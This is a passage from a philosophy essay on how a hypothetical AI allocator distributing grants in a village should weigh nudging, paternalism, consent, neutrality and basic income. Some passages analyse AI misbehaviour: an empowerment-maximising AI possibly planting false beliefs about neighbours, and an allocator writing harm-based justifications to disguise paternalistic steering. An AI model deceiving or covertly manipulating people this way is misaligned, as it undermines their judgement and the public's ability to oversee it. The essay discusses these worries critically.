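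Libertarian paternalists can say that a nudge overrules nobody, since it leaves every option in place. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch answered in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010) that liberty involves control over one's own evaluation and deliberation as well as a range of options. Exploiting people's inertia, or their tendency to misread certain wording, takes away some of that control in a way that giving them reasons does not. They concluded that such nudges may threaten liberty, broadly understood, as much as open coercion does.

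A clinic requirement, like the clearing condition, is at least open, so the gambler can resist it. But if the allocator moves the "withdraw all" button to the third screen of an app, he may never find out that it is steering him. Many other nudges don't interfere with deliberation, and some help it. A monthly statement, for example, gives him an accurate total of losses he may prefer not to add up. A rough test is whether a nudge would still work after the allocator had explained exactly what it was doing and why. The statement passes, as do instalments, which work mainly by keeping the cash out of his pocket, but the hidden button probably fails.

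### Some default must exist, but nobody has to aim it

The claim that influence is unavoidable seems to answer all these objections. The philosopher Philipp Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, examines it using the example of a workplace pension. An employer can enrol staff and let them opt out, leave them out and let them opt in, or make everyone choose before doing anything else. The first two arrangements both set a default. A forced choice doesn't, but it is mildly coercive and the order of the answers may still affect what people choose, so the employer can't entirely avoid influencing staff.

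Koralus thinks that much less follows from this than Sunstein supposed. For many choices, a large number of equivalent wordings give about the same results, and researchers have to work hard to find one that makes a significant difference. A choice can also have a setting that nobody designed, just as many old cities grew street by street without a planner. In *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), Sunstein counted even a steep hill or a romantic moon as choice architecture. Koralus compares this to arguing that garden architecture is inevitable because the uncharted Amazon has plants in it. Sunstein also doubted that the distinction between acting and failing to act makes sense. But a liberal government needs that distinction, since it has no right to stop many things and must therefore leave them alone.

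Nobody can blame the allocator for having a payment date, since there must be one, but that doesn't show that it may search for the date that best controls the gambler. It could keep the date that villagers are used to, draw lots, let the council decide, or ask each person. All of these would affect behaviour, but they wouldn't count as steering because the allocator wouldn't have chosen them for that effect. Hausman and Welch accept that shaping people's choices must be permissible where it is unavoidable, which covers having a date but not choosing one to control behaviour.

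The cafeteria example still applies in some cases. If the allocator knows that monthly payments leave several people hungry and that nobody much cares about the date, choosing the schedule at random would be negligent. But when people do care, it can ask them. Human administrators had a fair excuse for not asking ten million people how often they would like their money, because asking was expensive. An AI system that can hold ten million conversations doesn't have that excuse. The recipients' attention is still limited, though. Koralus agrees that people would face too many questions if they had to decide everything actively, so it makes sense to keep defaults for small matters and ask about the large ones.

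He also raises a problem with the claim that some nudges are morally obligatory. If concern for people's welfare can oblige an official to nudge, it isn't clear why it wouldn't sometimes oblige them to use force. Conly would agree and see this as a reason to accept more coercion.

### When the allocator knows far more than the recipient

Mill was thinking of officials who know little about the people they govern. An AI allocator might have ten years of a gambler's spending records and might predict better than he can what he will later regret. It would then interfere in the wrong place much less often, and Mill's argument from knowledge would be a good deal weaker.

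Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, is hopeful about AI-powered "choice engines" that help consumers choose, which the law might authorise or even require. They could correct for poor information and for *internalities*, which are harms people do to their future selves, while leaving people free to choose. A choice engine might tell the gambler how many dinners he could buy with the money Saturday's bet would cost him. Sunstein says that such engines might also nudge or require people to take account of externalities, but that is a separate purpose and needs its own justification. Because people care about different things, he wants to preserve a lot of freedom of choice, even where people harm themselves. He also warns that the engines could share human biases or develop new ones, and that ill-informed or self-interested people could use them to exploit consumers.

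A choice engine advises someone who is spending his own money. An allocator that used the same knowledge to set the terms of the gambler's grant would be doing something quite different, even if it predicted equally well.

Knowledge of individuals would also make nudges more precise. Koralus cites research finding that warning labels on sugary drinks had only a small effect on people with poor self-control, whom they were mostly meant to help, and a larger effect on everybody else, who disliked them. An AI could show the warning only to people who would benefit. But if every villager gets a different nudge, they have no shared policy to object to, as they would with a label everyone sees. The allocator could post a notice that its messages may contain nudges in the public interest, but Koralus expects this to be about as useful as the cookie banners on European websites. This is a problem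 for Sunstein, who holds that officials owe citizens transparency.

Koralus also asks who would buy an assistant that showed them gruesome warnings they hated. He infers that many personalised nudges make sense only if someone other than the user controls the system. That inference seems hasty, since some gamblers choose to join schemes that bar them from betting. The gambler in the village, however, hasn't chosen the allocator.

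Koralus's larger worry is that nudges reduce learning. Science and markets improve because many people try different things and respond to the results, whereas a nudge depends on one model of how the world works. The more decisions people make through that model, the less they find out for themselves. He gives the example of pensions. For much of the twentieth century, many workers could expect a pension from their employer without deciding anything, so it was sensible to take what they were given. When those schemes declined, the same habit left people exposed. Automatic enrolment solves today's problem, but it keeps the habit and moves a great deal of money into index funds, which may create new risks. Koralus would therefore judge a default by whether it is correct now and, more importantly, by how it affects people's ability to adapt.

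This argument adds a mechanism to Mill's case for experiments in living. The pension story illustrates the mechanism but doesn't prove it, since Koralus gives no evidence that automatic enrolment has made anyone less able to adapt. The point about scale is harder to dismiss. Ten thousand caseworkers make different mistakes, and people can compare the results. If a single allocator is wrong about what is good for people, it applies the same mistake to everyone at once, and there may be nobody outside the scheme for comparison.

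Better knowledge can even strengthen the objection from autonomy. A clumsy official who tries to steer the gambler will often fail, which leaves much of the gambler's life under his own control. He would lose that control to an allocator that predicts him accurately. Koralus adds that people partly discover what they value by making decisions. If an AI takes part in most of those decisions, it may shape the standards by which people later judge it. If the gambler said after five years that he was glad of the allocator's help, it would be hard to know how much weight to give his approval.

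Koralus would build AI systems that act like a good philosophy tutor, who raises the questions a student needs to consider and doesn't mind which answer the student reaches. His test is whether a person's judgement would survive the questions that the person would take seriously on reflection. By that standard, asking the gambler how much money he would like to have left on the twentieth would help him. Telling him that nine in ten villagers have stopped betting might change his behaviour faster, but perhaps only because he doesn't like to be the odd one out. The proposal suits a personal assistant better than a distributor. A distributor still has to choose when to pay the gambler, and if his tutor also controls his income, he may give whatever answers he thinks will keep the money coming.

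### Asking people first

Paternalism is much less of a problem when people consent to being steered. *Positive Alignment*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, accepts that an AI meant to help people flourish could become paternalistic. This would happen if it had hidden values, pushed everyone towards a narrow set of goals, and excused the pushing as kindness. The paper distinguishes consented guidance, in which people authorise a system to hold them to their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces the goals. It compares consented guidance to hiring a doctor or lawyer, who knows more than the client but leaves the final choice to the client.

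Suppose that on the twentieth the gambler asks the allocator to pay him weekly and to ignore any request he makes on a Friday night. Complying isn't paternalism as defined earlier, because he has consented. The difficulty comes when he withdraws that consent on Friday night. One workable arrangement is to let him cancel whenever he likes but delay the cancellation by a week, so that neither his original request nor his Friday-night change of mind binds him permanently.

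*Positive Alignment* leaves the harder questions open, including which values a system should promote, who specifies them, how people can meaningfully consent, and how developers can train such a system without producing manipulation, flattery or uniform moralising. Consent is especially doubtful when the body asking for it also provides the resources people live on. If the allocator offered 20 extra units a month to anyone who accepted its guidance, nearly everyone would agree, but that would be little evidence that they wanted the guidance.

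### Protecting people's power instead of their welfare

An allocator could also stop trying to work out what is good for people. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, the theoretical paper whose equal split of resources came up earlier, takes this approach. The AI it describes estimates how likely a person would be to reach each goal they might have, without forming beliefs about which goals they want. To measure the person's power, it raises each probability to a set exponent, adds up the results and takes the logarithm to base 2. The paper suggests 2 as a natural exponent. Someone who can be certain of reaching whichever of two goals they choose has 1 bit of power, and someone with four such goals has 2 bits. With an exponent of 2, four goals that each have an even chance of success come to 0 bits, the same as one certain goal.

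How strongly the AI protects the people with least power depends on a setting for inequality aversion. If that setting is 4, reducing one villager from two attainable goals to one, which removes his last real choice, would be wrong no matter how much it gave to up to fifteen others who also began with two. In a village of ten where everyone begins with two, no gain to the others could justify it.

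This AI has no opinion about betting, but it cares about how much power the gambler will have next week, and he will have very little if he loses the grant. The paper suggests, without a formal proof, that the AI would give people the means to harm themselves only if it believed they most probably wouldn't do so. It might therefore hold back his money, which would be a form of paternalism that protects his future options rather than his welfare.

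The measure can also produce oddly long menus. The paper shows that the AI would limit the number of options it offers, because people choose less reliably from long lists. But if someone picks the option he wants 95% of the time from a menu of two, the formula with the exponent at 2 gives him about 18 options, from which he would get what he wanted only about 53% of the time. Many people would rather have five options and usually get the right one, but an AI that ignores their actual goals cannot take that preference into account.

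More worryingly, according to the paper, the AI might give people false beliefs about one another when the truth would make them less able to reach their goals. In the village, it might tell everyone that all their neighbours had promised to clear the channels. The paper proposes a penalty for such deception, which suggests that respecting people's power doesn't automatically lead to respecting their judgement. These predictions all come from small models or informal argument, so they show what the objective rewards rather than how a real system would treat people.

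### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

The companies that build these systems have taken positions on autonomy, though mostly with conversation in mind. Anthropic tells Claude to lean towards people's autonomy when they want help with something legal that endangers only themselves. It also forbids Claude to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency, which is close to the distinction Hausman and Welch drew. Anthropic admits Claude's behaviour may not always match these ideals.

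The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) aims to give users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible. To avoid paternalism, the company makes as many of its instructions as possible easy to override. It also promises not to let anyone use its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one that its models should pursue on their own initiative. For example, a model asked to help with a business plan for a tobacco company should write it without first asking for an ethical justification. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record two later updates to the Model Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026. The main changes concern teenagers, false premises and candour about what a model can do, and none alters the general position on adults' autonomy.

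Much of this assumes that users can leave. OpenAI gives wide latitude to developers, the customers who build products on its models, and trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules will do worse in an open market. A ministry that used such a model to distribute grants would be the developer, and the villagers couldn't switch to another provider. If the ministry told the model to withhold the gambler's money until he had seen a counsellor, the model would generally comply unless it judged that a higher rule forbade it. So the company's dislike of paternalism mainly restrains the model's own initiative and does much less to restrain the ministry.

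### A gift of $250

The forms of steering discussed so far all act on the recipient's choices. An AI could also leave those choices alone and adjust its gifts so that the choices make no difference to the outcome. In *Free to Optimize*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) imagines an AI whose goal is for you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750 if left to yourself, so it gives you $250 and goes away. You then earn the predicted amount and end up with $1,000,000.

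By simple accounting, 99.975% of the money comes from your own work. But if you had been going to do nothing all year, the AI would have foreseen that too and given you the whole million. A different AI, by comparison, might give you a flat $1,000,000 whatever you were going to do.

| What you earn | Gift that tops you up | Your total | Flat gift | Your total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
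| $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

With the top-up you always finish with $1,000,000, however much you earn. An economist would say this taxes earnings at 100%. The flat gift lets you keep whatever you earn on top of it. Yudkowsky concludes that the flat gift constrains you less, even though it is 4,000 times as large as the $250.

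An obvious reply is that the AI has already gone, so if you stop working now, $250 is all you will have. Yudkowsky answers with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a very good predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone and leave a smaller prize beside it. He would take only the closed box, because he treats its contents as depending on his decision even though the predictor has already acted. He likewise thinks that the AI would have given you $1,000,000 if your decision had been to slack off. People who reject that reasoning have less cause to mind the $250.

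Yudkowsky accepts that the flat million would be just as constraining if the AI had chosen it in order to leave you with exactly $1,999,750. Two identical payments can then differ in value because of how the AI chose them, which he admits is a strange thing to care about. He defends this by saying that people sometimes care how they reach a result as well as what it is. For example, if you want to make something of your own life, it matters that you do it yourself, whereas if you want a cure for cancer, it doesn't matter who finds it.

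One reader of the essay objected that your future still depends heavily on what you do. If you work, the AI gives you a pittance and you earn your fortune, whereas if you don't, it gives you a fortune and you live in idleness. Those lives are very different even if you end up with the same amount of money. This seems right, and it limits the argument, because the AI controls your bank balance but not everything else. The same reader doubted that someone who didn't care how he became rich could care so much about how the AI had decided on its gift.

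Another commenter suggested ignoring the AI's reasoning and asking only what it would have done if you had worked more or less. Somebody added that the results should differ in proportion to the difference in your effort. This version is more useful for judging an allocator, because outsiders can check a payment schedule much more easily than a motive. The philosopher Toby Ord asked how two people in identical mental states could be having different amounts of "fun", Yudkowsky's word for what makes life worth living. Yudkowsky replied that his theory is about what is worth having, which includes facts outside one's head, such as whether the woman you love is a real person. Anyone who thinks that only experience matters will see no loss in the $250.

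The village equivalent of the top-up would be an allocator that aims for everyone to finish the month with 300 units and sets each grant from a forecast of the person's earnings. A landless villager who takes on extra work would get a smaller grant and still finish with 300. Equal grants would leave her better off for working, and a fixed payment for clearing the channels would too, as long as the rate didn't change with the forecast. The argument therefore doesn't rule out conditions, but it favours expensive kinds of help. For ten people who would each earn $999,750, the top-up costs $2,500 in all and the flat gift costs $10 million. An allocator with a fixed stock can't be so generous, and if it stops adjusting grants to people's needs, the landless villager will get no more than the neighbour with a good field.

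### Rules that people can plan around

The essay's own solution comes from law. Yudkowsky once thought it foolish for courts to follow earlier decisions, since later judges know more. He changed his mind when he learned the usual reason, that people can make contracts and plans only if they can predict what courts will do. On this view, the law exists to provide a predictable setting in which people can improve their own futures, rather than to make the world perfect.

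Yudkowsky would like a powerful AI to help people by giving them a world with better rules, "stable and understandable enough" for them to use, and otherwise leaving them alone. People don't pray to gravity to spare their aeroplanes, because they know it has no exceptions. They learn how it works and build better aeroplanes. They would certainly pray to an AI that did make exceptions. If the AI decided every grant case by case, applicants would have good reason to spend their time on seeming deserving. Yudkowsky also worries that people who rely on being rescued stop using their own strength, as some heirs to large trust funds do. He rejects an AI that helps in secret, because people want to steer their own lives and not merely believe that they do.

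One commenter applied this to welfare benefits. He was about 99% sure that he would rather have fixed rules, with a known sum for a known number of weeks, than a government employee who judged how much he deserved or whether the money would encourage him to laze around the house. Another proposed an unconditional income for everyone.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Its AI would make binding commitments about its own future behaviour, because people reach more of their goals when they know how it will respond. OpenAI makes a related argument for publishing detailed rules for its models even as they become more capable. It says that a published rule can change only if somebody changes it openly, and that people can argue about it.

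Other readers of the essay objected that a system that values consistency above correction will repeat its mistakes, and one of them thought it absurd to call courts that work this way a justice system. Another argued that rules can't be both precise and simple, because removing ambiguity takes complicated language. Yudkowsky himself gives modern legal systems a low failing grade on this point, because nobody can know all the regulations any more. When someone worried that good rules would be too complex for people to follow, he replied that the process that produces the rules can be beyond human understanding as long as the rules themselves are not. The most basic complaint came from a reader who wanted "fundamental choices" rather than choices within a scheme that an AI had invented. No allocator can meet that demand, because it can't distribute anything without a scheme, but it can let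 the villagers write the scheme.

A rule of this sort for the gambler might let every villager choose between monthly and weekly payments, and switch with a week's notice. The rule is easy to understand and treats everyone alike, and the allocator doesn't have to form an opinion about how the gambler lives. But he may choose monthly payments and go hungry. The allocator would then have to let him go hungry when it could easily prevent it, or make an exception for him and explain to the other nine villagers why they can't have one.

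## Neutral distribution: arguments for unconditional shares, and their limits

An allocator could avoid deciding how the gambler, or anyone else, ought to live by paying each of the ten villagers 100 units a month, whether they spent it on bets, goats or hymn books. Neutrality seems to support this policy, but a policy can favour a way of life in several ways, and avoiding one doesn't rule out the others.

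### Neutral in what respect?

In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), the political theorist Alan Patten sorts the usual definitions of neutrality by whether they concern the intention behind a policy or its results. Under *neutrality of aim*, an allocator may not adopt a policy in order to make a particular way of life more or less successful. Under *neutrality of justification*, its basic reason for a policy may not be a judgement about what a way of life is worth. Under *neutrality of effect*, it may not make any way of life more successful than its rivals, compared with some suitable starting point, unless it makes up the difference elsewhere.

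Suppose the allocator gives 20 extra units a month to anyone who joins the village church. If it does so because it believes the church's teachings, both its aim and its justification are biased. If it has no view about God but has noticed that churchgoers quarrel less, its justification is neutral, because people of every faith want fewer quarrels. Its aim is still biased, since it is trying to make the church grow. Patten describes a case that is arguably neutral in both respects, though most people would still call it taking sides. Legislators who don't know whether the majority's religion is true make it the official one so that more citizens will respect the state.

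Judging neutrality by effects would rule out the official church, but it would also rule out nearly everything else. Suppose one villager wants to read and needs 20 units a month for books, while another wants to paint in oils and needs 150 for materials. Equal payments of 100 give the reader more than enough and leave the painter 50 short. If the allocator pays them 20 and 150 instead, both can pursue their hobbies, but the reader gets 80 less than an equal share only because her tastes are cheap. Handing out nothing would favour whoever already owns a good field. Ways of life differ in what they cost and in how many companions they need, so every distribution makes some of them easier than others. Patten makes the same point about basic liberties. Where people are free to leave, boring and unpopular ways of life struggle to keep their members, and liberals don't think anyone owes those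 ways of life compensation.

Patten proposes a different test, *neutrality of treatment*, under which a policy must itself accommodate rival ways of life equally. A state fails this test if it taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in a rival one at 25%, even if it intends no insult and nobody changes their habits. A council that opens its field to any team sport passes, even if the village has too few cricketers for a game. He treats this neutrality as a weighty reason that other important purposes can override.

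Outsiders can apply this test to an allocator's published rules, and it catches mistakes that a well-meaning allocator might miss. The rule that pays villagers for clearing the irrigation channels has a neutral purpose, but if the work always falls on a Saturday, an observant Jew has to give up the 100 units a month that her neighbours can earn in an afternoon. Offering a choice of days would solve that.

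### What Rawls would hand out

The American philosopher John Rawls thought that a just society should measure people's shares in *primary goods*. These are things that help people whatever they want from life, such as income and wealth, the powers that come with offices, and the social conditions for self-respect. In his view, someone who loves reading and someone who loves painting have equal claims to these goods, and each has to plan around her share.

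Rawls's *difference principle* requires that the people with the least have as much as possible. If ten people share a fixed stock of 1,000 units, that means 100 each. Suppose one of them, an engineer, could repair a sluice and raise the stock to 1,200, but would do it only for a share of 165. The other nine could then have 115 each, so the principle allows the bonus. If she would do the work for 120, everybody could have 120, and the principle would no longer support giving her more than the rest.

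A neutral distribution doesn't have to be unconditional. The engineer's bonus is steering, because the allocator sets it to change what she does. But it is also neutral, because it depends on what the repair adds to everyone's share rather than on whether repairing sluices is a good way to live.

Rawls's account is hard to apply because someone has to combine the primary goods into a single index to tell who has the least, and it isn't obvious how many units of income make up for having no say in the village council. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* considers this problem unavoidable. It also objects to the absolute priority that Rawls gives to the worst-off. An allocator that followed the principle strictly would give ten villagers 41 units each rather than give nine of them 200 each and the last one 40.

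### An auction of flour and wine

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted equal shares to reflect what other people give up because of each person's choices. In two 1981 essays, he imagined shipwrecked strangers dividing the resources of an uninhabited island. They agree that a fair division must pass the *envy test*, which it fails if anyone "would prefer someone else's bundle of resources to his own bundle", even without feeling envious.

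The envy test alone is too easy to pass. If an allocator traded all the food in the village store for wine and gave everybody the same number of bottles, the teetotallers would have no reason to prefer anyone else's share, but they would have nothing they wanted. So Dworkin's castaways appoint an auctioneer, who gives each of them the same number of tokens, proposes a price for every lot, and adjusts the prices until each lot has exactly one buyer.

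Suppose the store holds 12 sacks of flour and 12 bottles of wine, and three villagers have 60 tokens each. The baker wants only flour, the drinker wants only wine, and the cook spends half her tokens on each. The auctioneer starts at 6 tokens for a sack or a bottle. The baker asks for 10 sacks and the cook for five, three more than the store has, and the drinker and the cook ask for three bottles too many. At 7.5 tokens, the villagers ask for exactly 12 of each. Then the cook gives up cooking and spends all her tokens on wine, so the auctioneer runs the sale again.

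| | Price of flour | Price of wine | Baker gets | Cook gets | Drinker gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cook wants both | 7.5 | 7.5 | 8 sacks | 4 sacks, 4 bottles | 8 bottles |
| Cook wants only wine | 5 | 10 | 12 sacks | 6 bottles | 6 bottles |

After either sale, nobody would swap bundles. The baker and the drinker also do better than they would with identical shares of four sacks and four bottles, and the cook never does worse. The cook's new taste leaves the drinker with two fewer bottles and the baker with four more sacks. Wine becomes expensive because two people now want it, and each pays for keeping it from the other. Equal shares in this sense can look very unequal. Pomona College's *Dworkin's Auction* (2022), a set of course notes, gives the example of a small flat in Manhattan worth as much as a large ranch in Wyoming. Another set, Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics,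 & Economics 160*, points out that more than one set of prices may pass the envy test, so there may be no single answer to what an equal share is.

An allocator that agreed with Dworkin would have good reason to pay in cash, so that villagers could bid for what they wanted. It wouldn't top up the gambler's grant after a loss, because Dworkin holds people responsible for the results of deliberate gambles, which he calls *option luck*. Being born blind is *brute luck*, for which nobody is responsible, and he would compensate for it through an imaginary insurance scheme. The allocator would estimate how much cover the average person would have bought if everyone had faced the same risk, collect the premiums as a tax and pay the claims. The villager with a bad back would probably get more than 100 units. A similar scheme would protect people whose talents earn little. Dworkin wants shares to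 vary with people's ambitions but not with their natural gifts.

The insurance for talents is the weakest part of Dworkin's theory. He imagines an agency that knows everyone's abilities and preferences and can calculate what insurance they would buy. An AI system might come closer to that than any government office, but better data can't remove a conflict that the economist John Roemer found. He showed that, within Dworkin's framework, no scheme can meet four modest conditions together, including that extra resources should never make anybody worse off and that the scheme shouldn't harm the people it is meant to help.

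### Why feed a surfer?

In 1971 Hawaii began to require a year's residence before people could claim welfare, because hippies were arriving for the beaches and the comparatively generous benefits. "There must be no parasites in paradise," said the Hawaii senator Wadsworth Yee. Rawls later reached much the same conclusion by adding leisure to his list of primary goods. If the standard working day is eight hours, someone who does no work has eight extra hours of leisure, which Rawls counted as equal to the worst-off worker's whole share. A person who surfs all day off Malibu has therefore already had his share and must find a way to support himself.

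On this view, an allocator that gives nothing to an idle villager isn't punishing him, because it counts his free time as his share. But this depends entirely on the exchange rate between free time and resources. If his eight hours counted as 60 units instead of 100, the allocator would still owe him 40.

The anthology *Basic Income* (Widerquist, Noguera and colleagues, 2013) reprints the best-known reply, published in 1991 by the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs. Van Parijs wants the people with the least *real freedom*, meaning the resources to live as they choose, to have as much of it as possible. He imagines two equally talented people, Crazy, who works hard for a high income, and Lazy, who prefers to take it easy. Each has a right to an equal plot of land. If Crazy farms both plots, she owes Lazy the value of his. If a plot would rent for 30 units a month, Lazy gets that amount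 however he spends his days, and he is living off his own share of the land rather than Crazy's work.

Taxes on land and inheritances wouldn't fund much of an unconditional income. Van Parijs put gifts and bequests at about 10% to 15% of national income, and he accepted that taxing them heavily would shrink them. So he counted jobs as a resource too. When good jobs are scarce, the people who hold them earn more than they would if everyone could compete for those jobs freely. Van Parijs treats the difference as a kind of rent on something that belongs to everybody, and he argues that taxing it could fund a substantial unconditional income in a rich country. He thinks people with attractive jobs, including himself, take more than their fair share, while surfers don't.

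The main objection is that unconditional shares break a duty of *reciprocity*. Stuart White, a political theorist, holds that people who willingly enjoy the benefits of cooperation should make a productive contribution if they can. The contribution doesn't have to equal the benefit, and people with disabilities can do less. On his view, a surfer who could work but instead takes a living income exploits the people whose cooperation produces it. White largely exempts the value of land from this duty, because nobody made it. He would share the value of jobs only with people who are willing to contribute, since jobs exist only because people cooperate.

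Gijs van Donselaar, another philosopher in the anthology, objects even to the payment for land. Suppose there are four identical plots. Lazy wants to farm one and Crazy wants to farm three, so both could have what they want. But if each starts with two plots and the right to rent them out, Crazy has to pay Lazy for a plot he never meant to farm. Van Donselaar calls this relationship parasitic because Crazy would be better off if Lazy didn't exist, while he would be worse off without her. The description seems accurate, but it also fits any landlord who rents out a field he doesn't want to farm, so people who accept ordinary rents would need another reason to object to Lazy's.

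Karl Widerquist answers the reciprocity objection by applying it to property owners. He argues that they oblige everyone else to keep off the land and its resources but give nothing in return, and that an unconditional income would compensate people for this obligation.

For the village, White's principle supports requiring everyone who can to help with the channels, provided that the allocator adjusts the task to what each person can manage. Van Parijs would pay people who never help, but even he would try to influence their conduct. BIEN's *Should surfers be ostracized?* summarises a 2011 article in which the political scientist Simon Birnbaum examines Van Parijs's support for publicly enforcing a strong work ethos alongside the unconditional grant. The surfer would get his money, and society would encourage him to feel that he ought to be working. This also steers him, and it fits poorly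 with the claim that his way of life is as good as any other for the purposes of justice.

### When machines do the work

Most of the case against the surfer assumes that other people work to feed him. That would no longer be true if AI systems grew the food and maintained the machines, as they might in the economies for which people are now designing redistribution schemes. White himself makes a relevant exception. He imagines five people on an island who work together for ten years and then all die at once. Five newcomers arrive and find the machines the first group built. White would treat those machines like land, because a newcomer who takes an equal share of them isn't living off anyone who is still working.

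Rawls's way of counting leisure would also fail. He said that a society which counts leisure as part of people's shares must make sure that fruitful work is generally available, and here it wouldn't be. Van Donselaar's complaint wouldn't apply either. Lazy wanted little land only because he disliked farming it. If robots do the farming, he has as much use for land as Crazy, so each would be better off without the other and neither is a parasite.

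The dispute would then be mostly about who owns the machines. White's exception covers only what earlier generations left behind, and the people who built and financed the machines might live for decades. The builders could say that the surfer is living off their past work, even if nobody is working now. Van Parijs would also have to find the money elsewhere, because without jobs there is no rent on scarce jobs. Presumably he would look to the machines, which would be worth far more than the inheritances he had in mind.

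A work condition would become much harder to justify. If a robot can clear the channels in ten minutes, making a villager spend an afternoon on them gives her neighbours nothing. The allocator could defend the condition only by arguing that work is good for her, which is paternalism, or that a life of work is better than a life of surfing, which is not neutral. It might still ask for contributions that machines can't make, such as jury service. But the reciprocity objection keeps most of its force as long as half the village has to work so that the other half can eat.

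### Should the allocator support better ways of life?

*Perfectionists* reject neutrality. They hold that some ways of life are better than others and that the state may promote the better ones. Joseph Raz, whose theory of authority came up earlier, defended this view in 1986 by appealing to autonomy, which most neutralists also value. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains, he argued that people can live autonomously only if they have an adequate range of valuable options. A villager whose only options are ten betting shops is no freer than one with a single betting shop. So, on Raz's view, the state may support good options that would otherwise disappear and make worthless ones more expensive. He allowed coercion only to prevent harm, but unlike Mill he included harm to the person being coerced.

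Suppose the village choir has four members and will close unless it gets 100 units a month for a teacher and a hall. If the allocator pays, everyone's grant falls from 100 to 90. If it doesn't, the four singers must each pay 25 units to keep the choir open. Raz could argue that the choir is worth saving even for the six who don't sing, because they or their children might want to join one day.

Quong extends his complaint about paternalism to such subsidies, even though they force nobody to sing. He thinks the allocator denies some villagers' equal moral status if it pays for the choir on the grounds that singing is better than betting. Perfectionists reply, much as Conly did, that allowing for people's mistakes is no insult. A government that enforces a disputed view of justice also assumes that some citizens are mistaken, without denying their equal status. This reply seems right about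 a subsidy that the allocator openly defends with reasons. It is less convincing if the allocator singles out one villager's pastime to discourage, since that villager would have good reason to take it personally.

Another objection is that, even if singing is better than betting, leading a person into activities he doesn't value probably can't improve his life. This objection is strong for religious worship, which seems pointless without belief. It is weaker for the arts, because someone who goes to a museum only for a tax break may still benefit from the visit. It also gives little reason to keep the betting shop open, since removing a bad option doesn't force anyone into a particular good one.

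Patten's objection is about fairness and applies whether or not anyone feels insulted. He borrows it from Rawls, who thought that once shares are just, the state has no more reason to make people pay for public benefits they don't want than for other people's private expenses. Patten's example is a lacrosse facility funded by taxpayers, many of whom dislike lacrosse or don't care about it. In the village, six people would each give up 10 units for someone else's hobby. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* argues that a moderate policy need not be unfair to any particular group. For example, it could give the footballers and the painters comparable support, which Patten would also accept.

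Some perfectionists go further towards neutrality and hold that the state should treat two ways of life alike whenever reason can't rank one above the other. An allocator could then support singing and football equally while refusing to support betting, but it would still need someone entitled to rank betting below the other two.

### A minimum that everyone needs

The *capability approach*, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed, falls between these positions. It judges people's shares by what they can actually do and be. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, apply it to AI systems that are supposed to benefit people, and they adapt Sen's notation:

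b = f(x; s, c)

Here x stands for a person's resources, s for conditions in the society, c for the person's own characteristics, and f for the way they use their resources. The result, b, is a set of *functionings*, such as being well fed or being able to get to the market. Two villagers with 100 units each can end up with very different functionings. If one of them can't walk and spends 30 units on transport, she has 70 left for everything her neighbour buys with 100.

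In the same anthology, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objects to Van Parijs that an equal income best suits healthy adults who look after nobody but themselves, since disabled people and carers need more resources to be equally free. She also argues that people owe one another the particular freedoms that let everyone live as equals, such as health and education, rather than freedom in general. On her view, a society should therefore fund schooling ahead of surfing, even if some people prefer to surf. An allocator with limited resources that followed this reasoning would open a free clinic before raising everybody's grant.

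This approach isn't neutral, because someone has decided that health matters more than surfing. But the bias is limited to a basic minimum, above which people can live as they like. London and Heidari want an AI system both to respect people's basic entitlements and to help them with their own plans. Fixing a problem unrelated to what a person wants to do can become unjustified paternalism. By that standard, a clinic is a benefit if the gambler is free to visit it or not, but much more doubtful if he must attend to be paid. The approach therefore gives an allocator a reason to provide some things in kind, but little reason to make people use them. Its weakness is the list of basic functionings. A short list leaves people a lot of freedom, but if the list grows to include appreciating music, the approach becomes perfectionism again.

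### Charging people for harm

A neutral allocator can still take account of what people do to one another. In Dworkin's auction, people already pay for what their choices cost others, and charging them for damage as well is a small step. The same reasoning applies to a shared stock. If the village woodland regrows 100 loads of wood a year, each of the ten villagers can take 10 loads without depleting it. Someone who takes 15 has taken five loads from the neighbours or from next year's supply, and owes their value. Without such a charge, unconditional equal shares can run a stock down to nothing, as they did in the common-pool game that Koster and colleagues used.

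The charge has to match the harm. Suppose people walking home from the village tavern wake the neighbours and break fences, and that each visit costs the neighbours 2 units on average. A neutral allocator would charge 2 units a visit and pass the money on to the neighbours, without needing an opinion about drinking. A villager who values the evening at 5 units more than he spends there will pay the charge and still be 3 units better off, and the neighbours will lose nothing. Someone who values it at only 1 unit more will stay at home.

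Now suppose the allocator wants the villagers to drink less and sets the charge at 8 units. Both stay at home. The keener drinker gives up an evening worth 5 units to him to spare his neighbours a harm worth 2, so the charge makes no sense as a way to protect them. The other 6 units are meant to change him. If the allocator says the extra units are meant to protect his liver, it is being paternalistic, and people can argue with it on those terms.

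It could also keep the charge at 8 units and change the breakdown, perhaps to 2 units for noise and fences, 3 for damage to community morale and 3 for the bad example to children. Every item now looks like a harm to other people, and a capable AI could produce a forecast to support each one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that officials' aims aren't always visible, which is one reason some theorists instead test the justifications officials give in public. An allocator that wrote its own justifications could pass that test while still planning to improve the drinkers. It could treat the surfer the same way, by listing the hours he doesn't work as a harm to the community. That would turn the reciprocity objection into a claim about harm without justifying either.

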